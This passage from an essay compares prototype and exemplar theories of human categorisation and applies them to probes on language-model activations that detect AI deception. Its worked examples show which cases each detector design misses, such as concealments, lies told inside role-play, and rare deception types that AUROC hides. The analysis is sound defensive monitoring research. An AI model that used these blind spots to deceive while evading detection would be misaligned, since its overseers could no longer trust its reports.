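With shapes, people made more errors on 1110 than on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts, and the difference was statistically reliable. The exemplar column also matches nearly the whole order of difficulty. The results with faces are less clear. People again made more errors on 1110 than on 1010, but the difference was statistically reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who had mastered the task. They also found 1110 far easier than the equal-weight exemplar model predicts, making about half as many errors on it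 as on 1101. Medin and Schaffer let the features differ in importance, which improves the fit.

After training, people no longer reliably classified 1010 more accurately than 1110. With shapes, they classified 1010 correctly 88% of the time and 1110 78% of the time. With faces, they classified both correctly 97% of the time. On this later test, the exemplar model and the additive models predicted the order of the items about equally well.

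People put the unseen item 1111 in category A 94% of the time with shapes and 98% with faces. The exemplar model with a fraction of 0.3 gives it a 0.86 probability of being put in A, slightly higher than the probability it gives 1010, which people had seen in every round of training.

Every prototype score in the table is positive, so a mean-difference probe would sort all nine items correctly. The 5-4 categories therefore contain atypical cases but no exceptions in the sense used here. They test how hard people find each item, but provide little evidence about what happens when the averages give the wrong answer.

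### Categories that no weighted sum can separate

The 5-4 categories are linearly separable, which means that comparing some weighted sum of the features to a threshold sorts every item correctly. A linear probe can learn only categories of this kind. If people relied on averages, they should find separable categories easier to learn than others.

Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, tested this in four experiments and found no evidence that separability is a major constraint on people. One of their comparisons used these items:

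| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | 1010, 0110, 0001, 1100 | 1110, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| Not separable | 0001, 0100, 1011, 0000 | 1000, 1010, 1111, 0111 |

In the separable version, counting the 1s is enough to tell the categories apart, because every member of B has three and no member of A has more than two. In the other version, no weighted sum of the features can separate the categories. Category A includes 0100 and 1011, which together have exactly one 1 on each feature. Category B includes 1000 and 0111, which also have exactly one 1 on each feature between them, so the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights. If a weighted sum put the A items and the B items on opposite sides of a threshold, those totals would differ.

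An exemplar model does not predict that the separable version will be easier. In that version, any two items that differ by a single feature belong to opposite categories. In the other version, four such pairs share a category and three do not.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about which kind of category is easier to learn. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) found the non-separable categories reliably easier, and in one subgroup of learners the exceptions were easier than the other items. They concluded that the data are incompatible with a pure prototype account, but that exemplar models and some more sophisticated forms of abstraction remain possible. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, turned the items in the table into four-letter nonsense words and trained two groups of 16 people for 560 trials. By the end, accuracy was 93% on the separable version and 82%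 on the non-separable version.

These categories are so small that a person can memorise all eight items after seeing each one dozens of times, as Smith, Murray and Minda objected in *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997). They repeated earlier studies, but with larger, better separated categories, and their results suggested that prototypes and separability may matter more for such categories.

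Blair and Homa (2001), in *Expanding the search for a linear separability constraint on category learning*, varied the size of the categories while keeping the proportion of exceptions constant. 9% of people failed to learn the exceptions when each category had three members, and 81% failed when each had nine. So people can learn categories that no weighted sum of features separates, but mostly when there are few enough items to remember.

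### Exceptions that people got wrong for 200 trials

Most early experiments compared prototype and exemplar models only at the end of training. Smith and Minda fitted them at every stage, which showed whether and when people learn exceptions.

Their main stimuli were six-letter nonsense words. Each category had a prototype, such as *gafuzi* for one and *wysero* for the other, and the remaining words mixed letters from the two. In the non-separable version, each category had seven words: the prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five of its six letters with the opposite prototype. People saw each word 40 times and got feedback every time.

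Accuracy on the prototypes rose quickly, but accuracy on the exceptions didn't improve for more than 200 trials. During those trials, people put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary members in the right one. By then they had heard the correct answer for each exception about 16 times. They learned the exceptions over the remaining trials.

Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers in blocks of 56 trials. They measured the misfit by adding up the squared differences between predicted and observed accuracy on the 14 words, so lower is better:

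| | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| First 168 trials | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Last 168 trials | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Early on, no setting of the exemplar model could reproduce people's average performance. If it matched their low accuracy on the exceptions, it underpredicted their accuracy on the prototypes by 19 percentage points on average. If it matched their accuracy on the prototypes, it overpredicted their accuracy on the exceptions by 44 points. Later the prototype model failed instead, because it can't classify an exception correctly and still get the ordinary members right.

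When the categories were separable and had no exceptions, the prototype model fit reliably better early in practice in one of two experiments. After long practice, however, the exemplar model fit better, with a misfit of 0.20 against the prototype model's 0.43, because people became more accurate on the less typical words than the prototype model can predict.

### Rules with a list of exceptions

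A person could also get the exceptions wrong at first and right later without averaging anything. In 1994 Robert Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed a model called RULEX, short for "rule plus exception". The learner first looks for a single feature that sorts the items perfectly. If none does, the learner settles for one that mostly works and memorises the exceptions.

In the 5-4 categories, the rule "A if the first feature is 1" works for seven of the nine items and fails on 0111 and 1100. The same rule for the third feature fails on 1101 and 0110. With faces, people made the most errors on these four items. But the four are also the closest to the boundary set by the averages, so the errors alone do not show that people used rules. Individual error patterns suggest that a minority did, since only about a fifth of the people who learn the 5-4 categories make more errors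 on the two exceptions to one of these rules than on any other item.

Smith and Minda checked whether simple rules could explain their results. For each person, they found the best one-letter rule and the best two-letter rule. On the non-separable words, the misfit averaged 1.14 for two-letter rules, compared with about 0.50 for the prototype model, and one-letter rules fit even worse. The rules they tested didn't include memorised exceptions, which RULEX also uses, but people hadn't memorised the exceptions early in training.

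If one person follows the first feature and another follows the third, their averaged answers can look as if everyone weighed all the features. Smith and Minda report that averaging across people before fitting puts the prototype model at a disadvantage. When they fitted the models to each person separately in their first experiment, the prototype model fit better for 17 of 32 people in the fifth block of trials and for 10 of 32 in the seventh.

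As a detector, RULEX would be a linear probe with a short list of stored exceptions. It falls between the two designs, but unlike a mixture, it uses all its extra memory for the cases that the simple rule gets wrong.

### Did a few small categories decide the debate?

By 2000 exemplar models had become the leading account of how people categorise, and much of the evidence for them came from one set of categories, known as the 5-4 design. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 data sets from eight articles that used this design. They argued that it encourages memorisation because the categories are small, poorly structured and hard to learn, and that the results may not apply to other categories.

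They also found that the exemplar model fitted the data better only because it reproduces people's extra accuracy on items they have trained on. Other models, such as a prototype model with an added memory for training items, fitted equally well once they could do the same.

Good evidence supports the point about memorisation. After a correction for guessing, people learn which category each of the nine items belongs to no faster than they learn a separate name for each item, so the grouping doesn't seem to help them.

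Exemplar and prototype theorists disagree about how damaging this is. Exemplar theorists think people memorise and classify items by the same process, so a task that people solve by memorising is still a fair test. Prototype theorists think the processes are different, so they see the 5-4 results as mostly about memory.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how consistently they act on it. Under the basic exemplar formula, a person answers A 70% of the time if category A has 70% of the total similarity. A person who always chose the category with the larger share would answer A every time. An extended version covers the range in between by raising each category's summed similarity to a power before comparing them.

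Suppose that, in the seven-word categories, every letter counts equally and each mismatched letter multiplies the similarity by 0.7. The basic model is then correct 74% of the time on a prototype and 40% on an exception, which is too close to guessing to match what people did early on. Cubing the sums changes the figures to 96% and 23%, which is much closer to the performance of a confident learner who keeps getting the exceptions wrong.

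Nosofsky and Zaki showed that the extended model could account for all of Smith and Minda's results. It also predicted people's answers better than prototype models did when the tests included new items, which most of Smith and Minda's experiments lacked. New items are the more relevant test for a detector, since it will be used on transcripts that don't already have labels.

Consistency doesn't matter for a detector with a threshold, because raising both sums to the same power leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. It therefore affects neither the AUROC nor which cases a suitably adjusted threshold flags. For such a detector, both versions of the example above put the prototype on the right side and the exception on the wrong side. Sensitivity does matter, because with equal weights the exemplar model starts to classify the exceptions in these categories correctly once the similarity per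 mismatched letter falls below about 0.37. Smith and Minda's estimate of sensitivity rose during training, and by the end it corresponded to a similarity of about 0.1 per mismatched letter.

The same results support two accounts of learning. People may begin with a prototype and switch to stored examples, or they may store examples throughout and become better at telling them apart. The model fits do not show which account is right. On either account, practised learners correctly classify the exceptions that beginners get wrong.

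Smith and Minda's complaint that the evidence was narrow still looks fair, because eight articles that share one design provide much less support than eight with different designs. Their own evidence was also narrow, since three of their four experiments used nonsense words.

### Both kinds of memory in one brain

Because people's behaviour often fits both models, some researchers tested the models against brain activity. Michael Mack and colleagues reported in 2013 that activity in several brain regions tracked the predictions of an exemplar model, while no region tracked those of a prototype model. Bowman and Zeithamova found the opposite in 2018. The two studies used different categories and stimuli, so the results might reflect the tasks rather than how memory works in general.

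In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020), Bowman and colleagues tried to encourage both kinds of memory in a single task. People learned two species of cartoon animal, the Febbles and the Badoons, that differed on eight features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype by two features, close enough that the prototype was easy to pick up. To draw attention to individual animals, the researchers showed each one with its name instead of having people guess and get feedback. Between study sessions, people classified old and new animals in a brain scanner.

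During learning, participants' accuracy fell steadily with an animal's distance from the prototype, which both prototype and exemplar models can explain. Participants were also more accurate on training animals than on new ones equally far from the prototype (83% against 77%), which a pure prototype model cannot explain.

For the brain analysis, the researchers calculated how closely each test animal matched the stored prototypes and how closely it matched the stored examples, then looked for regions whose activity rose and fell with either measure. This can distinguish the models even when they predict the same answer. For instance, both models assign an unseen prototype to its species with high confidence, but the animal matches a stored prototype perfectly and none of the stored examples exactly.

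The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked prototypes, while the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex tracked individual examples. Other research links the prototype regions to combining related memories and the exemplar regions to keeping similar memories apart. The evidence is firmer for the exemplar regions, where the exemplar signal was significantly stronger than the prototype signal. In the prototype regions, the difference between the two signals wasn't significant during learning.

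Bowman and colleagues found that prototype and exemplar signals grew together while people were learning, mostly in the second half, with no shift from one to the other. In the final test, after the last study session, only the prototype signals remained, and people's extra accuracy on training animals was no longer significant. By then the prototype model described 66% of participants better than the exemplar model did. The researchers suggest that memories of individual animals may have weakened once the study sessions stopped, or that people fell back on whichever knowledge was strongest.

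### Accounts that let the data choose

In rational accounts, researchers work out what a learner should store, given the data so far, and then check whether people do something similar. The models that Griffiths and colleagues unified offer a natural explanation for why people learn exceptions late. One odd word is weak evidence for a separate cluster, so the learner at first treats it as an unusual member of an existing cluster. Repeated feedback strengthens the evidence for a separate one.

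MacLellan and colleagues use a tree instead of a fixed set of clusters. Their model is a version of Cobweb, which Douglas Fisher introduced in 1987. The root describes all the items, and the branches below it describe smaller and smaller groups. At each node, the model stores how often each feature value occurs. When a new item arrives, the model can add it to an existing group, start a new group, merge two groups or split one. It chooses the option that makes group membership most informative about the features.

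To classify an item, the model combines predictions from up to 100 nodes and gives more weight to those that fit the item best. Broad nodes behave rather like prototypes and narrow ones like stored examples, so the model isn't limited to one level set in advance.

MacLellan and colleagues report that their model explains the results of Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, Medin and Schaffer, and Smith and Minda at least as well as several older models, including Medin and Schaffer's own. It has far fewer adjustable settings than the older exemplar and additive models. But it explains which items are hard better than it explains how people learn them, because it learns much faster than people do. On the 5-4 categories, it needed two rounds of training on average, while 13 of Medin and Schaffer's 32 participants had not completed an error-free round with the shapes after 16 rounds.

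### When does each account do better?

The number of examples has the clearest effect on which model fits people's behaviour better. In 2001, Minda and Smith varied the size of categories and found that the prototype model did relatively better with larger categories and with more complex stimuli. One likely reason is that people find it harder to memorise examples as the number grows, whereas an average takes up no more memory for a hundred examples than for four. A computer can easily store a hundred activations, so large categories need not favour prototypes in a detector.

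Category structure also matters, because an average describes a category poorly when its members have little in common. Smith and Minda describe structure with the ratio of similarity within categories to similarity between them. The prototype model did well at first on their six-letter words, which had a ratio of 1.8. On their four-letter words, where the ratio was 1.2, it never had an advantage, and by the end its misfit on the non-separable version was 0.73, against 0.13 for the exemplar model.

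However, the four-letter words also belonged to smaller categories and had fewer features. Smith and Minda acknowledge that any of these differences could have caused the change. Blair and Homa's experiment is better evidence on the effect of category size, because the proportion of exceptions stayed the same.

Practice makes exemplar models fit better when the same items are repeated, as they were in most of these experiments. Smith and Minda's participants saw each six-letter word up to 40 times. Seeing 40 different words once each would give people little chance to memorise any of them. In Bowman and colleagues' final test, held after the study sessions had ended, the signs of memory for individual items disappeared, which suggests that such memories may need refreshing.

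The choice between prototypes and exemplar sets matters most for exceptions, because a model that relies only on averages gets them wrong no matter how long it is trained. People can learn exceptions, but they need many corrections for each one, and in large categories most people never learn them.

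## Do the human results carry over to neural network activations?

Most of the stimuli in the last section had four to eight features, and people often saw the same items dozens of times. An activation has several thousand numbers, and a developer may have only a hundred labelled examples of deception, all of them different. With more dimensions and fewer examples, averages generally work better than stored examples, provided that the network already places members of a class near one another.

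### Ten thousand photographs

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, tested prototype and exemplar models on photographs instead of invented stimuli. They had 2,570 people sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck, which produced 511,400 judgements, or about 50 per photograph. They then compared how well each type of model predicted the way people's answers were divided on each photograph. The participants already knew the categories, so the study tested how people use familiar categories, not how they learn new ones.

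Both kinds of model need a list of numbers for each photograph, and the researchers tried five sources:

- the raw pixels
- a hand-designed summary of the edges in the image
- a generative network that had learned without category labels
- AlexNet, a network that classified 82% of these photographs correctly
- DenseNet, a newer network that classified 93% correctly

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well with features from AlexNet or DenseNet, and poorly with the other three feature sets. The two kinds of model differed little with any of the five. Even with raw pixels, the better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. But similar results with poor features are weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good, since both were predicting badly.

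The prototype models that did well had learned how much weight to give each dimension. A prototype model that weights all dimensions equally did worse than the best models. Learning the weights took about half a million human judgements, and nobody has that many labels for deception.

Training also shaped the features of AlexNet and DenseNet to separate these same categories with flat boundaries, which should help prototypes. To study the effect of dimensionality separately, Battleday and colleagues simulated artificial categories, some made of two clusters each. The exemplar model's advantage grew with the number of examples when there were few dimensions, but in many dimensions the two models did equally well even with many examples.

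Geometry helps explain this. In two dimensions, one class can easily lie between two clusters of the other. In a thousand dimensions, randomly placed clusters lie at nearly right angles to one another, measured from the middle of the data. Suppose two classes have two equal clusters each, and all four centres are at distance 1 from the middle and at right angles to one another. The squared distance from any centre to its own class's average is 0.5, and to the other class's average it is 1.5. Choosing the nearer average therefore classifies every cluster correctly, although neither class has any members near its average.

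### What sets the error of an average

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out how many examples a prototype needs. They took ResNet50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and showed it photographs of 1,000 other kinds. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the network's activations for a few examples of each to form two prototypes, then tested these on further photographs. Accuracy was 92.0% with one example of each kind and 98.6% with five. With an untrained copy of the network, five examples gave only 56%, so the prototypes' accuracy depended on what the network had already learned.

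Their theory treats each class as a cloud of points and predicts how often a member of class $a$ ends up closer to the average of class $b$. In slightly simplified notation, the main formula is

$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S + B/m}{\sqrt{(1/D + O_b)/m + O_a}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per class. SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, and the error is the area under a standard bell curve beyond that value. A ratio of 1 means an error of 16%, and a ratio of 2 means 2.3%.

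The **separation**, $S$, is the squared distance between the two classes' true averages, divided by the spread of class $a$. The spread is the average squared distance of the class's members from their own average.

**Bias, $B$,** is the spread of class $b$ divided by the spread of class $a$, minus 1. An average of a few examples is less accurate for a more varied class. It therefore tends to be further from new cases, and members of that class are misclassified more often. With one example of each flower, the method recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. A probe with thousands of honest examples and twenty deceptive ones has a similar problem, because only its deceptive average is inaccurate. Adjusting the threshold can correct for this.

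**Dimensionality, $D$,** is the effective number of directions in which the class varies. It was about 35 in ResNet50, although each activation had 2,048 numbers. A high $D$ helps when there are few examples. The estimated average is off in some random direction, but the error only matters if the new case deviates in a similar direction, which is less likely when there are many directions.

The **overlaps** $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much each class varies along the line between the two averages. $O_a$ is $S$ multiplied by the share of class $a$'s spread that lies along that line.

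The table below applies the formula to two classes with equal spread, a separation of 0.5, and 2% of their spread along the line between their averages.

| Examples per class | Error when D = 5 | Error when D = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 13% |
| 5 | 14% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

More examples reduce every source of error except $O_a$, because new cases still vary even when the average is perfectly placed. If 10% of the spread lay along the line instead of 2%, the error would never fall below 13%. A trained linear probe can do better by tilting its direction away from the variation.

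The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and one of them may not be small for probes. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, which applies the theory to brain scans, includes this term, which measures how much the two classes vary in the same directions. Honest and deceptive reports about the same coding tasks probably vary in many of the same ways, which would increase the error when there are few examples.

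### How many examples do nearest neighbours need?

Sorscher and colleagues also compared averages with a single-nearest-neighbour rule. They varied the number of dimensions by keeping only the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Their theory predicts that the number of examples nearest neighbours need to beat averages grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In ResNet50, nearest neighbours overtook averages at about $e^{D/10}$ examples per class, where $D$ is now the number of components kept, which gives 7 examples for 20 components and 148 for 50. Extending the formula to 100 components gives about 22,000.

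So stored examples work better than prototypes when the classes vary in few dimensions and there are many examples, as in most of the classic human experiments. The 10 in the formula comes from one image network, so it is a poor guide to how many examples of deception to collect. The exponential growth is more general, and it suggests that a few hundred more examples will not be enough for a nearest-neighbour probe to match a prototype in a space with hundreds of effective dimensions.

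This result counts more against nearest neighbours than against exemplar detectors in general. Sorscher and colleagues report that the nearest-neighbour rule was close to the best exemplar setting in their data. But a Gaussian exemplar detector behaves like a prototype at very low sensitivity, so with a separately chosen threshold it should do about as well as a prototype in any number of dimensions.

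They also tested the widest-margin flat boundary, which logistic regression approaches when its penalty is small. This boundary matched the prototype up to about eight examples per class and did better with more. Nearest neighbours did worse than both with small and moderate numbers of examples. For a team with a hundred labelled examples, a trained linear probe may therefore be a stronger alternative to the prototype than a set of stored examples.

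Sorscher and colleagues found that prototypes almost never misclassify their own training examples when there are many dimensions and few examples, which weakens a common objection to prototypes. But each training example pulls the class average towards itself, so a probe can classify an unusual training example correctly and still miss the next case of the same kind. With five training examples that deviate in unrelated directions, the squared distance to the class average is 0.8 times the spread for a training example and 1.2 times the spread for a new member of the class.

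### Why distances become less informative

Suppose two classes differ by four standard deviations in one direction and vary equally in 999 others unrelated to the label. With distance measured in standard deviations, the squared distance between two random members of the same class averages 2,000 and typically varies by about 89 either way. For members of different classes, the average is only 16 higher. The nearest stored example is therefore often nearest by chance, and with 100 examples per class, the nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong roughly a third of the time.

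Averaging removes much of this chance variation. With the same 100 examples per class, the prototype's error would be about 9%. A detector that used only the relevant direction would have an error of 2.3%, so the irrelevant directions also increase the prototype's error.

There are three common ways to change the distances before comparing cases.

**Projection** keeps only some directions. If the designer kept ten directions in this example, including the relevant one, the chance variation would fall from 89 to about 9, and the difference of 16 would stand out. This helps nearest neighbours most. However, principal components are chosen for how much the data vary along them, and deception may account for very little of the variation in a model's activations, so projection could remove the signal along with the noise.

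**Whitening**, the rescaling in linear discriminant analysis, makes the data vary equally in every direction. It stops a few large irrelevant directions, such as topic or text length, from dominating the distances. But it also enlarges thousands of small directions, and the result looks much like the example above, where distances are of little use to a nearest-neighbour rule. Whitening also requires an estimate of how activations vary, and a small labelled set has too few activations to provide one. If deception is rare, ordinary unlabelled traffic could provide enough, since almost all of it is honest.

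**A learned metric** uses labels to set the weight of each direction, as in the better models of Battleday and colleagues. It can keep a small but relevant direction that projection would discard. But learning a separate weight for each of several thousand numbers from 200 labels would mostly fit noise, so the designer needs a strong penalty or far fewer weights.

Switching to more meaningful features does not reliably help either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets using sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a large set of features, most of them zero for any given text. The probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no average improvement at any training set size tested, from 2 to 1,024 examples.

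### From images to language models

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues is not limited to images. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) used it to predict how well networks would distinguish abstract rules not seen in training. In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) confirmed that it applies to several layers of the language model LLaMa-3-8B and to an OpenAI text embedding model. They also found geometric properties, and changes from layer to layer, that are unique to language models, so we should not assume that figures such as ResNet50's 35 dimensions hold for them. They studied categories of concepts, and their result does not show that deception has the same geometry.

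Practical evidence also suggests that text classifiers can work with few labels. In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill tested penalised logistic regression on a small language model's internal representations. On 17 sentence-classification tasks, the regression often matched or beat a large language model after training on only dozens of examples per class.

A related question is whether language models themselves learn categories from averages. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a prompt containing a series of labelled sentences and asked them to label another. The labels had no ordinary meaning and depended only on which side of a chosen direction each sentence's activation fell on.

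The models learned the labels well when the direction was among the eight in which activations varied most, and poorly when it ranked 32nd or lower. Of six simple learning rules, a prototype rule best predicted the models' answers, ahead of an exemplar rule and a nearest-neighbour rule. But some other linear rules classified the sentences more accurately from the same activations. A probe that copied the models' apparent method would therefore lose some accuracy, and it might do poorly on concepts that lie along directions of low variance.

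### What unlabelled data can add

Developers can collect as many unlabelled activations as they like. Semi-supervised learning combines such data with a few labels, for example by finding clusters before any labels are available. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether it helps to assume that the data form clusters around prototypes. The researchers trained networks to compress unlabelled images, some with a built-in set of adjustable prototypes and some without. They then classified new images by their nearest labelled neighbours in the compressed space.

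On handwritten digits, accuracy was 94.2% without prototypes and about 98% with 20 or more. With only ten prototypes, two digits got none, and accuracy was 94.8%. Prototypes made almost no difference on the kind of photographs that Battleday and colleagues used, where accuracy was 41.3% without them and 40.6% to 42.2% with them. After the researchers removed the four categories that people confuse most, accuracy was 51.7% without prototypes and 55% to 57% with them.

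So prototypes helped most where the categories already formed distinct groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network trained without labels may find groups that people do not care about, such as images with blue or green backgrounds instead of images of deer or horses. Unlabelled transcripts from a coding agent would probably group by programming language or task much more readily than by honesty.

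Their results also show stored examples doing well in conditions that should favour them: a small compressed space and 60,000 training images. Assigning each digit to the nearest of 500 prototypes gave 92.5% accuracy, while using the nearest labelled neighbours in the same space gave 98.1%. With so many training images, the study tested how useful prototypes are for organising unlabelled data, not how well a classifier does with a handful of labels.

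### Where the analogy breaks down

Brains and artificial networks can reach similar accuracy through different geometry. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in accuracy across the human visual cortex came from the distance between class averages, while differences across most layers of artificial networks came from the number of dimensions. Knowing which formula best describes people therefore gives limited guidance about which one will work on a network's activations.

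The choice of categories is a bigger problem. Sorscher and colleagues used only the most specific kinds of object in their collection, such as "wildebeest", and left out broad categories such as "mammal" and abstract ones such as "green" and "pet". Wildebeest look alike, so we would expect an image network to place them close together. Goldfish and horses look different, but both can be pets because of their relationship with an owner. Deception seems closer to "pet" than to "wildebeest", because the same true sentence can be deceptive in one conversation and honest in another.

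An average may represent a class poorly even when the class forms one connected region. If the members lie along a curve, their average can fall off the curve, where the model's activations never occur. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found this kind of curved structure in language models and concluded that purely linear accounts of concepts are often inadequate.

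High dimensionality helped the prototype with two equal clusters, but it helps much less when one cluster is rare. Suppose that blunt lies, concealments and honest reports each form a cluster, with centres at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to each other, and that concealments are 5% of the deceptive examples. The squared distance from the concealments' centre is about 1.8 to the deceptive average and 2.0 to the honest average, so the prototype still classifies concealments correctly, but by a small margin. If the angle between the concealments and the honest reports were 84 degrees instead of 90, the honest average would be closer. A difference of that size would not be surprising, since every sentence in a concealment is true.

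## Which unusual cases should each design miss?

The formulas and the human experiments suggest which unusual cases each kind of detector will get wrong. The predictions below are inferences from that theory, not reported results. A made-up two-dimensional example shows where most of them come from.

### Four kinds of text on a flat map

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a developer has 100 benign texts and 100 deceptive ones. Ninety of the benign texts are plain answers at (0, 0), and ten are role-play at (3, −3). Ninety of the deceptive texts are blunt lies at (4, 0), and ten are concealments at (0, 4). The first number could stand for how much of the text is false, which would explain why role-play scores close to blunt lies on it and concealments score the same as plain answers.

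The benign average is (0.3, −0.3) and the deceptive average is (3.6, 0.4). The mean-difference probe therefore has the direction (3.3, 0.7) and gives a text at $(x, y)$ the score $3.3x + 0.7y$. The threshold is 6.47, the score at the midpoint of the two averages, (1.95, 0.05).

The table compares this probe with a nearest-neighbour detector and a second linear rule, which adds the two numbers. The last row is a kind of deception that isn't in the training data.

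| Text | Position | Mean-difference score (flags above 6.47) | Nearest stored text | $x + y$ (flags above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | (0, 0) | 0 | Benign | 0 |
| Benign role-play | (3, −3) | 7.8 | Benign | 0 |
| Blunt lie | (4, 0) | 13.2 | Deceptive | 4 |
| Concealment | (0, 4) | 2.8 | Deceptive | 4 |
| New: lie inside role-play | (4, −2.5) | 11.45 | Benign | 1.5 |

The mean-difference probe misses every concealment and flags every benign role-play, while the nearest-neighbour detector classifies all four training groups correctly. Moving the probe's threshold can't fix both errors, because the probe catches the concealments only with a threshold below 2.8 and stops flagging the role-play only with one above 7.8.

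The probe's AUROC is still 0.99, because it scores a deceptive text below a benign one only when the deceptive text is a concealment and the benign one is a role-play, which is one pair in a hundred. A probe can therefore miss a rare type of deception entirely with almost no effect on AUROC, the metric most papers report.

Something similar could happen with real agents. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for three kinds of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The detector for all three had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Most of the deceptive runs involved falsification, so the AUROC is weak evidence of how well the detector catches concealment.

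### A lie told inside role-play

Suppose a model uses a fictional scene to mislead the user about something real, which produces the activation at (4, −2.5). The mean-difference probe catches this lie easily. The nearest-neighbour detector misses it, because the activation is 1.1 from the benign role-play and 2.5 from the blunt lies. Storing the role-play examples prevented false alarms, but it also caused this miss.

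Using more neighbours doesn't solve the problem, because no number of them gets all five kinds of text right. With up to 19 neighbours, the ten role-plays outnumber the blunt lies. With 21, the blunt lies outnumber the role-plays and the detector catches the new lie, but eleven plain answers now outnumber the ten concealments, and the detector starts to flag benign role-play.

An exemplar detector with gradual similarity can classify all five kinds correctly. With exponential similarity and a sensitivity of 1, each role-play has a similarity of 0.33 to the new lie and each blunt lie only 0.08, but there are nine times as many blunt lies. The new lie's total similarity is 7.4 to the deceptive examples and 4.1 to the benign ones. Any sensitivity from about 0.4 to 1.5 works, but choosing one in that range is difficult because the detector classifies the four training groups perfectly at every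 sensitivity above 0.4. Cross-validation would therefore give the developer no reason to prefer 1 to 10, and at 10 the detector misses the new lie.

A mixture detector with a centre on each group behaves the same way if it weights each centre by the size of its group. If it ignores group size and picks the nearest centre, it makes the same mistake as the nearest-neighbour detector.

### What a trained linear probe learns from odd cases

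The rule $x + y > 2$ separates all four training groups with a single flat boundary. This boundary also has the widest margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression without a penalty approaches the widest-margin boundary. So a linear probe can avoid both of the prototype's errors without storing any examples, but it still misses the new lie because its $x + y$ is only 1.5.

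The widest-margin rule differs from the prototype because of the unusual training cases. If the training data contained only plain answers and blunt lies, the rule would be $x > 2$, which misses concealments and flags role-play, as the prototype does. Adding the concealments changes the rule to $x + y > 2$.

Adding only the benign role-play has exactly the same effect, so the probe would detect concealments without being trained on any. This result depends on the positions chosen for the example, but in general, harmless look-alikes in the training data can change which deceptions a linear probe detects, as well as reduce its false alarms.

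The penalty on large weights also affects which texts the probe misclassifies. With a penalty of $\lambda = 33$, logistic regression on these 200 texts gives roughly the rule $x + 0.66y > 1.97$, which classifies all five kinds of text correctly. With $\lambda = 1$, it narrowly misses the new lie. Both versions separate the training groups, so we again can't tell from the training errors which is better. Training time can have a similar effect, since Soudry and colleagues show that training approaches the widest margin very slowly.

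A very strong penalty brings back the prototype's direction, but it can make the threshold useless. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) shows this for the support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression. When one class is larger, a strong enough penalty moves the threshold so far that the classifier assigns everything to the larger class. This happens in the paper's example with 21 points in one class and 20 in the other. A developer with thousands of honest texts and twenty deceptive ones could get a probe that flags nothing, even though resetting the threshold would make it useful.

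A weak penalty has a different risk, which the two-dimensional example doesn't show. When each activation has thousands of numbers, a probe can fit each example of concealment using accidental features of its text, without learning what the examples have in common. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this kind of failure in models that classified photographs of birds. Most waterbirds in the training data appeared against water and most landbirds against land, so the background was a useful but unreliable clue.

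They trained logistic regression without a penalty on features from a fixed network, giving extra weight to the rare combinations. With 90 features, the error on the worst-classified group was 26.6%. With enough features to fit every training photograph, that error rose to at least 42.4%. These larger classifiers got the rare training examples right but still relied on the background for new ones. Discarding most of the common examples worked much better than giving the rare ones extra weight.

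If the first number in the worked example measures falsehood, then concealments are deceptive texts without the usual clue, like waterbirds on land. Benign role-play has the clue but isn't deceptive. Varied training data can therefore help a linear probe avoid the prototype's errors, but only if one direction fits all the groups and the probe learns that direction instead of memorising the unusual cases.

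A larger training set is not necessarily more varied. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes detected sabotage better as the training set grew. Each training set in that comparison drew equally on the same 28 families of examples, so the improvement came from more examples of each family rather than from new families.

### Predictions for seven kinds of unusual case

The table extends the reasoning to seven kinds of case. It assumes the exemplar set has fairly high sensitivity, because at low sensitivity it behaves like a prototype. Each prediction is a tendency, and the last column gives a result that would count against it.

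| Unusual case | Prototype | Exemplar set | Mixture | Trained linear probe | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
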